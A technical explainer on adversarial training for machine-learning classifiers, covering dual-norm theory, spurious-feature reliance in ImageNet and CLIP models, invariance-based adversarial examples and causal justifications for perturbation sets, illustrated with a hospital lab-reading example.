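Take a linear rule with weights $\theta$, and let $r = Y - X^\top\theta$ be its error on one case before any attack. A change $\delta$ to the features moves the prediction by $\delta^\top\theta$. If the attacker can use any change with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, the largest possible movement is $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The attacker picks the direction that makes the existing error larger, so

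$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-(X+\delta)^\top\theta\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2.$$

The attacker adds the same amount to every error, whatever its size. If the data are normally distributed and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is

$$\sigma^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q+\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2.$$

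Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) derived a similar worst-case loss in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* for an attacker who can shift the whole population within a Wasserstein ball. Their loss is $(\sigma+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2)^2$, which differs only by omitting the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$.

Adversarial training can lower this loss by reducing the errors or the dual norm of the weights. Suppose four features carry nearly the same information, and a rule puts a weight of 1 on one of them. Giving each a weight of 0.25 instead hardly changes the predictions. Against an $\ell_2$ attack, this lowers the dual norm from 1 to 0.5. Against an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the total size of the changes, the dual norm is the largest weight, so it falls to 0.25. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' sizes, which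 remains 1. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change all four features as easily as one, so spreading the weight gives no protection.

In the model that Moayeri and colleagues studied, the spurious features add no information once the core features are known, so ordinary regression with enough data gives them no weight. But because they are correlated with the core features, they can partly substitute for them, which makes them useful against an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack. In a simulation with two core and three spurious features, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attacker's budget. For very large $\ell_1$ budgets, all the weights become about equal in size, which would give the spurious features 60% of the total. When the researchers then disturbed the correlations between the spurious and core features, performance fell more for the rule that used all five features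 than for a rule restricted to the two core ones.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the rule used the spurious features only when they had a larger scale than the core features. A feature that varies ten times as much needs only a tenth of the weight to influence the prediction equally. Relying on such a feature reduces the sum of the weights, and a change of fixed size disrupts it less.

### The hospital example under attack

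In the hospital example, least squares already uses the lab reading, so adversarial training can raise or lower its weight. The table illustrates this, assuming that all the noise is normal and that the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ sum to one, so that training only decides how to split them. It gives the weight on the lab reading that minimises the loss under an attack with a budget of 1, both for a training hospital with a poor analyser ($v=3$) and for $v=0.2$, the average for hospitals A and B.

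| Limit on the attack | Dual norm of the weights | Weight on $X_2$, training $v=3$ | Weight on $X_2$, training $v=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (least squares) | – | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| $\ell_2$ | Root of the summed squares | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of the sizes | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Training against the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack pushes the two weights closer together. With $v=3$, least squares gives the dose the larger weight, so training against the $\ell_2$ attack moves weight onto the lab reading. This raises the error in the new hospital, where $v=10$, from 1.19 for least squares to 1.60. With $v=0.2$, least squares gives the lab reading the larger weight, so the same training moves weight away from it and lowers the error in the new hospital from 6.97 to 4.49. Whether adversarial training helps under this shift depends on which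 feature least squares relies on most.

The $\ell_\infty$ attack changes nothing here because the weights are positive and always sum to one. But if the hospital with $v=3$ records the lab reading in units that make its values ten times as large, the same attack raises the lab reading's share of the prediction from 0.25 to 0.45.

If the weights need not sum to one, adversarial training also makes the rule more conservative overall, but the direction of the $\ell_2$ results does not change. With a variance of 4 for $X_1$, the weight on the lab reading rises from 0.25 to 0.32 in the first case and falls from 0.83 to 0.64 in the second.

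### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, one for each combination of two network sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two attack norms and five budgets. They compared each with an ordinary network of the same size.

The ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget classified 56.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. A fair comparison therefore has to measure each network's loss of accuracy relative to its own accuracy on these photographs. When the researchers added noise or blur, which damages object and background alike, all the networks kept about the same fraction of their original accuracy. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions, the adversarially trained networks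 kept a smaller fraction than the ordinary one.

ObjectNet changes how objects look as well as their backgrounds, for example by showing a chair on its side, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Two other benchmarks do, by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones. The ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

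For Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. All these comparisons use the same two ordinary networks, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. But the gaps also grew almost steadily with the attack budget, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

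The other two benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which part of each image shows the core features. The researchers added noise to that part or to the rest and compared how much each harmed the networks' performance. Networks trained against larger $\ell_2$ attacks were relatively less sensitive to the core regions in both datasets. The $\ell_\infty$ networks showed this only in RIVAL10, which has ten classes instead of a thousand. Moayeri and colleagues suspect the reason is scale. With ten very different classes, making one class's background look like another's takes a large change, while with a thousand classes a small change may be enough.

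*ObjectCompose* (2024) also reports both sides of the trade-off. Adversarially trained ResNets lost much accuracy when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of objects with ordinary alternatives. But when the researchers optimised the new backgrounds to fool a classifier, networks trained with larger budgets did better.

### When a spurious feature protects the model

A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack, as long as the feature stays correlated with the label. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and trained ordinary networks on them. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain without an attack.

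The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of the full brightness range. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change pixels by at most 8 of 255 levels, or about 3%, which is too little to turn a red image green. The network can therefore still use the tint to classify an image when the attack has obscured the animal. If later images have the opposite tints, relying on the tint produces errors.

This limits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that a small change can reverse. Some spurious features are fragile in that sense, but a background or a strong tint is not. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) demonstrates in toy networks that adversarial training selects features by fragility. The networks had to represent many features in a limited number of dimensions, and the researchers built 70 of the features to be non-robust. The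 adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 in every setting, even where ordinary networks had room for all the features and dropped none. Selecting features this way does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones that are hard to perturb.

### Separability and the strength of the correlation

Moayeri and colleagues also found that $\ell_\infty$ training reduced reliance on backgrounds in some cases, which their theory does not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation.

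Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. A simplified two-stage version fits a linear classifier to the original data, uses it once to compute an attack on every training case, and then fits a second classifier to the altered data. The two classifiers are compared on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

There are two classes and two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious feature agrees with it in a share $\zeta$ of cases. Each feature forms two clusters, and its separability is

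$$m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of one cluster, $-\mu$ the centre of the other, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise. A larger $m$ means that the clusters overlap less and the feature is easier to learn.

A version with a least-squares classifier shows why both quantities matter. Let the noise in each feature have variance 1. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1 moves both features 0.1 units towards the wrong class. This reduces the core feature's average signal from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1-0.1$. The spurious feature's average signal starts at $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because examples where it disagrees with the label cancel some of those where it agrees, and falls to $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2-0.1$. The adversarially trained classifier shifts its weight towards whichever feature lost the smaller share of its signal.

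| Core signal | Spurious cluster centre | Agreement with label | Average spurious signal | Core loses | Spurious loses | Reliance on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 0.60 | 10% | 17% | Falls |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.35 | 10% | 7% | Rises |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.35 | 5% | 7% | Falls |

The paper's full analysis shows the same pattern. When the correlation is moderate, $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the training data improve accuracy under the shift for a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is very strong, they help only if the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one.

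An $\ell_2$ attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The first classifier already gives less weight to the spurious feature because that feature is inconsistent, so the attack removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's signal than of the core feature's. The second classifier then relies more on the spurious feature. Accordingly, the paper finds no consistent improvement with $\ell_2$ attacks.

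All the experiments use synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. The calculations also assume a very small perturbation budget of 0.01, with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3. Ordinary adversarial training, with a fresh attack at every step, gave similar results on the synthetic data, which supports the two-stage shortcut. For photographs, nobody has a good way to measure how separable "bird" and "water" are, so an analyst cannot yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help on a given dataset.

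### Better features for new tasks

Adversarially trained networks have generally worked well when reused for a different task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted networks trained on ImageNet to twelve other image datasets, including ones of aircraft, flowers and food. They tried both training only a new last layer, with the rest of the network fixed, and retraining the whole network.

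| Accuracy on the new task | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer, average of 12 datasets | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| New last layer, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% |
| New last layer, CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Whole network retrained, average of 12 datasets | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The advantage is large when the network is fixed but almost disappears when the whole network is fine-tuned. More than half of the fixed-network advantage comes from the two CIFAR datasets. The advantage also depends on the attack budget. The best $\ell_2$ budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that a large budget destroys fine detail, which matters less for the low-resolution CIFAR images.

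Moayeri and colleagues took their twenty networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues released, so networks from the same collection transfer better and rely more on backgrounds. These findings are compatible because, in the transfer experiments, the new last layer learns from images of the new task that come from the same source as the test images. If aircraft usually appear against the sky in both sets, a network that uses the sky loses no accuracy. Transfer accuracy measures how much useful information the features carry, which can include information about the background.

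Adversarially trained features also seem closer to human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP were significantly better than ordinary versions at judging which of two images people would find more similar to a third. People also use backgrounds when comparing whole images, so this result does not show that the features concern only the main object.

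Resistance to attack is harder to transfer to a new task than accuracy. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not keep their robustness after full retraining on CIFAR-10. An analyst can repeat adversarial training on the new task, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks as starting points for this on six small datasets. Adversarially pretrained networks clearly did best when little computing power was available for the retraining. When more was available, networks pretrained in the ordinary way on large labelled datasets did best. The tests covered small attacks and corruptions such as blur and snow, so they do not show how the networks would handle new backgrounds.

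Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that in a simplified setting, robustness can transfer to new tasks without retraining. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn a new task from examples in their input. A simplified transformer with enough layers, adversarially trained on many classification tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on a new one from unaltered examples alone. An ordinarily trained transformer does not, even with unlimited data. However, the adversarially trained transformer is less accurate on unaltered inputs and needs more examples.

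The best robust classifier in this setting has weights proportional to

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average signal, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise, and $\tau$ a number that grows with the attack budget. Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero. Suppose two features have a signal of 1 each, with independent noise of variance 0.1 and 1. The ordinary classifier weights them 10 to 1. With an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1.04, $\tau$ is 1 and the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1. The transformer therefore carries the same spreading of weight to every new task. In Kumano's setting this is harmless, because the tasks differ only by a rotation of the features and no correlation breaks between the examples and the test. If the noisier feature were a spurious one, the robust classifier would depend on it more than the ordinary one.

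### Tests on large models

CLIP is a harder test because it starts out fairly robust to changes of setting. Full adversarial training multiplies the already large amount of compute needed to train it, so most developers have only fine-tuned it on adversarial versions of ImageNet images, using methods such as TeCoA and FARE. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained ΔCLIP adversarially from the start, on about a billion web images. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images. It uses the stronger versions of TeCoA and FARE, and includes OpenCLIP as a second ordinary model.

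| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ObjectNet as a share of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 68.9% | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8% | 59.9% | 0.82 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 39.6% | 0.53 |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 43.9% | 0.62 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 63.3% | 0.85 |

TeCoA left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged but lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 29 points. This fits the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues described, and the drop is larger than in their ResNets, but fine-tuning on ImageNet could narrow the model's abilities even without adversarial examples. A weaker version of TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy to 80.1% while ObjectNet accuracy fell to 47.6%, which looks like overfitting to ImageNet, the explanation that the ΔCLIP team favours. The comparison lacks a CLIP model fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet images, which would separate the effect of adversarial training from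 that of fine-tuning on ImageNet.

ΔCLIP kept a ratio similar to OpenCLIP's and still classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under an attack of 4 levels out of 255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. A strong defence against small changes therefore does not have to make accuracy on ObjectNet collapse. But ΔCLIP is also a larger model with different training data and sharper input images, and any of these differences could have offset a loss from adversarial training.

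*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including six CLIP models fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE. The audit used unmodified photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, and photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with the label "dog". The adversarially fine-tuned models averaged 34.2% on the first set and 31.6% on the second, both below ordinary CLIP. A readable word is a spurious feature far too large for a small pixel attack to create or erase, so training against such attacks doesn't penalize a model for relying on it. The doubt about overfitting also applies to these results, because the models come from the same two fine-tuning methods.

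The best model in the audit, SigLIP2, had no adversarial training. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data explain its lead, and recommend training on difficult natural images as well as synthetic attacks.

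## When a model ignores changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an input changes by less than some limit. Keeping the answer is correct only if the right answer also stays the same. A few extra strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network that still answers "3" is wrong. The usual measure of robust accuracy nevertheless counts that answer as a success.

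### Two kinds of adversarial example

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define this error using a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which gives every input the label people would give it, or $\bot$ if they would recognise nothing. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input it labels correctly, and $x^*$ an altered version of $x$ with $\lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$.

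| | Sensitivity-based example | Invariance-based example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Changes: $f(x^*)\ne f(x)$ | Stays: $f(x^*)=f(x)$ |
| Correct answer | Assumed to stay: $\mathcal{O}(x^*)=\mathcal{O}(x)$ | Changes to another class: $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\bot$ |

Standard robustness tests look only for sensitivity-based examples and never check the assumption about the correct answer.

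The limit on perturbation size separates sensitivity-based from invariance-based adversarial examples. Without it, a picture of a dog that a network labels "goose" is a sensitivity-based example if the starting image was a dog, and an invariance-based one if it was a goose. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and point out that only the starting image differs.

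In the hospital example, the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ is too invariant for hospital A. Among patients there with a dose of 1, average severity is 1.00 when the lab reading is 1 and 2.82 when it is 3, but the rule predicts 1 for both groups.

### New image, same output

Most networks discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to find out what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, whose last layer holds as many numbers as the image and can be used to compute the image exactly. On ImageNet, the classification depends on only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each class (the logits). The researchers combined the logits from one image with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

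The network classified about as well as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search found nearly the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Write $z_s$ for the logits and $z_n$ for the remaining numbers. Since the network loses nothing, the information that an image carries about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

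$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Training with cross-entropy raises $I(y;z_s)$. If one feature is enough to predict every training label, the network can minimize the loss with that feature alone, and adding others to $z_s$ doesn't lower the loss further. A network that classifies cows by their pasture therefore ignores the animal's shape.

The remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$, while the main network is trained to make that classifier fail. If the main network succeeds, $z_n$ holds no information about the label. If $z_n$ also stays uninformative after a later shift, and does not help to interpret the logits $z_s$, then the logits contain all the information that the shifted images still carry about their labels.

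To test this, the researchers added a clue about the class to the MNIST training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge encoded the class, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each class had its own background texture, and the test images had random textures. All the networks misclassified fewer than 1% of the training images.

| Error on test digits | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
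|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, with the remedy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's main reported improvement, of up to 38 percentage points, comes from comparing the remedy with the ResNet. With the architecture held fixed, the gains are 22 and 14 points. Many errors remain, because having the information in the logits does not ensure that the network uses it correctly once the clue is gone.

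### A distance that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how people measure the size of a change. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. The usual norms do not meet this condition. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise.

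No training radius requires the network to classify both pictures correctly. The radius must be at least 19 to cover the noise, and training at that radius also requires the network to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned one is as hard as the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class is enough to classify every new input correctly, because the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

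The lemma concerns a distance that is aligned everywhere, but training requires only that the allowed changes to each training image keep it within its class. A small enough ball usually meets this requirement, though even small balls turned out not to be entirely safe.

### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, an attacker can draw new strokes at 40% brightness and fade existing ones to 60%.

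Their algorithm takes a test digit and searches the training images of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then changes the digit to look as much like that match as the limit allows. A variant for the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts altered pixels, copies only the groups of pixels that matter, about 25 on average. The researchers made 100 images for each limit, and one researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

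Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The success rate was 55% for the $\ell_0$ images, 21% for the $\ell_\infty$ images with a limit of 0.3, and 37% for those with a limit of 0.4. Handmade images with a limit of 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

The table gives the share of successful automatic examples on which each network agreed with the new human label.

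| Network | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_\infty$, limit 0.3 | $\ell_\infty$, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The percentages in the middle column come from only about 21 images, but every defended network did worse than the ordinary one in every column. Sensitivity-based attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so it isn't a solution either.

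One network came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. It agreed with people on 63% of them (the paper's introduction puts this at 60%) and on only 12% of the handmade ones, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when people would label the changed image differently. The gap between 63% and 12% arises mainly because a person was much better than the algorithm at changing what people see.

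Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with $\ell_\infty$ limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the less often the network's labels matched people's, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 matched less often than an undefended one. The invariance extended beyond the limit used in training. A network trained at 0.2 withstood sensitivity-based attacks of 0.3 only 6% of the time, but it was more likely than an undefended network to miss real changes of that size.

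Such networks do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST is unusually tidy. Its digits are centred and upright, so shapes that fall between two classes are rare. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after a perturbation of 0.4, but it would be little help in recognising handwriting in general.

A simple example shows how training can favor such features. Suppose the true label is the sign of $x_1$, which is either $0.5$ or $-0.5$. A second feature, $x_2$, is either $1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label in 95% of benchmark cases but only 50.5% of cases elsewhere. An opponent with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not that of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore has a robust accuracy of 95% on the benchmark but is barely better than guessing elsewhere. The tint in Moayeri and colleagues' photographs was such a feature.

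### Photographs and text

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs sometimes change what the image shows, even within the usual limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their best network classified 73.7% of 10,000 test images correctly under a standard set of attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer.

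When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the 727 images, their network's score rose to 79.5%. If people got all the other images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. The team's extrapolation from networks of different sizes levels off at about the same figure. Ratings by three members of the research team are weak evidence for the exact number, and the attacks targeted an already robust network, which tends to result in more meaningful changes to the images. Still, a future network that scored 98% on this benchmark would probably be ignoring changes that people can see.

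Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the smallest edits that would turn an image into one of another class. Adversarially trained networks often kept the old label on the edited images, and they were less confident about training images that a small edit could move to another class. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training collapsed when the attacker was allowed to change each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.5. Many edited SVHN images lie about 1 unit from the original, so such an attacker can move many images about halfway to another class.

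Yeats and colleagues relied mainly on ordinary networks rather than people to check that the edits had changed the class. Ordinary networks also respond to patterns that people cannot see, so this check is weaker than the human study on MNIST. When the researchers inspected the SVHN edits themselves, they found that some had failed.

Results for much larger changes are mixed. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved from one ImageNet photograph towards another in small steps, each at right angles to the gradient of the loss so that the network's confidence would barely change. A goose became what looked like a terrier, but a ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with almost full confidence. The researchers then measured the network's average confidence in the original class over blends of the starting image and two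 such end points. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer. The transformer was also less confident about the original photographs after adversarial training, which accounts for some of its drop.

Language models make the same error. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes "obstinate" adversarial examples, in which an edit changes a text's correct label but not the model's prediction. It reports that adversarially trained models are vulnerable to them.

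Training on both kinds of example can help. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) achieved relatively high robustness to both by training a network on them together rather than on one kind after the other. The experiment needed human labels because the earlier algorithm for generating invariance-based examples often mislabeled them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a measure of perceived similarity to find attacks that should not change the label a person would give. For changes that may alter that label, it trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions for the original and altered images.

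### Justifying a perturbation set

Requiring a model to give the same answer throughout a perturbation set assumes that no change in the set affects the right answer. Whether that is true depends on where the data come from. In hospital A, which has a good analyser, two patients with the same dose whose lab readings differ by one unit differ in severity by 0.91 on average. In the new hospital, which has a bad analyser, the difference is only 0.09. Training a model to ignore one-unit changes in the reading would be a mistake in A and nearly harmless in the new hospital, yet the formula for the perturbation set is the same in both.

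One way to support the assertion that a set of changes is irrelevant is to learn the set from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a generator on real variations, such as one scene under different lighting, and uses its output as the set, as in the later test on slanted digits. Networks trained on these sets were more robust to changes in lighting and also did better on ordinary images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) trains networks against similar "models of natural variation" and also reuses a model learned on one dataset for others. The assertion now depends on the choices of whoever collected the examples. If they paired photographs of a mole taken a year apart, the generator may learn to turn harmless moles into malignant ones, and the classifier will learn to ignore the difference.

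Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with their old labels, makes the same assertion openly. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, analyse it as a search for the predictor $h$ with the lowest worst-case error over a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations:

$$\min_h\ \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ P\big(h(T(x))\ne y\big).$$

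They prove that for neural networks that start with an unrestricted linear layer, covering every linear transformation in the collection, such as rotating or masking an image, requires no more data than their bound for ordinary learning. The formula uses the label $y$ from before the transformation, even when a mask covers the whole animal and leaves nothing to recognise.

When nobody knows which transformations are relevant, Montasser and colleagues start with a large collection and look for a predictor with low error on as many as possible. This can expose some transformations that the predictor shouldn't ignore. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so no predictor can ignore that rotation and also classify real 9s correctly. But if the training data contain no 9s, the conflict never appears. MNIST hid excessive invariance in the same way because its data are so tidy.

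When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST, the networks' labels matched people's more often. The networks also became harder to train to withstand large perturbations, which is desirable because some of those perturbations change the digit. Networks trained with high perturbation limits still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

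PCS documentation could be extended to perturbation sets for trained models. The developer would record why each change should not affect the label, who decided this, and what people said when they saw the most damaging examples in the set. People's responses are the most useful part of this record because they can show that the developer was wrong. The MNIST study needed only forty people for this check. The choice of perturbations would still be subjective, as with PCS in general, and the check would not work for problems such as predicting hospital readmission, where no one can tell the right answer by looking at an altered record.

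### When required invariances conflict

Causal knowledge is another possible justification, and Binkyte and colleagues extend it to goals besides robustness. They assume that each goal requires stability under a different set of changes. A robust model should perform equally well in different environments. A fair model's predictions should not change with a protected attribute such as age. For privacy, adding or removing one person's record should barely affect the trained model. For explainability, predictions should respond only to relevant changes. However, a model can improve its accuracy on the training distribution by using any predictive correlation. Goals conflict when one requires a model to ignore something that another requires it to use.

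They also assume that a causal graph can separate the pathways through which a variable acts, so an analyst can block some and keep others. Their example predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission through lab results, a pathway they consider legitimate. It also affects readmission directly and through insurance type, and they consider both of these pathways unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in measurement artefacts, which do not.

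In simulated data, a general fairness penalty weakened the legitimate pathway along with the unfair ones and reduced accuracy. Adding noise to every feature for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer the type of insurance from the lab results. A model that used only the lab results and the hospital scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method trained on data from six hospitals, without the full graph, was more robust.

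The simulation is weaker evidence than these scores suggest, as Binkyte and colleagues partly acknowledge. The explainability score measures how much a model relies on the features they had declared legitimate, so the causal model gets a perfect score by construction. Fairness and privacy both depend on the type of insurance, so dropping that variable improves both, and the example contains little conflict between them.

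The accuracy result is also misleading, because only the causal model received the hospital as an input. Age and insurance do affect readmission in the simulation, so a model that had those two variables as well as the hospital could do at least as well on patients like those in training. The conflict between fairness and accuracy therefore remains, although the graph shows which information the analyst is giving up. The graph also cannot establish that the effect of insurance is unfair. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some disagreements are about values and that causality cannot remove them.

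The strongest objection is that the causal graph is uncertain. Binkyte and colleagues gave their model the true graph and concede that a wrong one can lead to the wrong invariances. For example, an apparent measurement artefact might be the mark of a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to move. A model that ignores the mark would then miss a sign of severe illness, even though the graph appears to justify ignoring it.

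Data often cannot show which graph is right. If hospitals A and B had equally good analysers, with $v=0.1$, their records would fit two accounts of the lab reading. In one, the illness raises the reading, so a rule meant for hospitals with unknown analysers should ignore the reading. In the other, the substance the test measures makes patients ill, so the rule should use the reading. For a patient with a dose of 1 and a reading of 3, the prediction is 1 under the first account and 2.82 under the second. A PCS analyst would report both predictions and the reasoning behind each graph. To choose between the graphs, someone would have to lower the level of the substance in some patients and see whether they recover.
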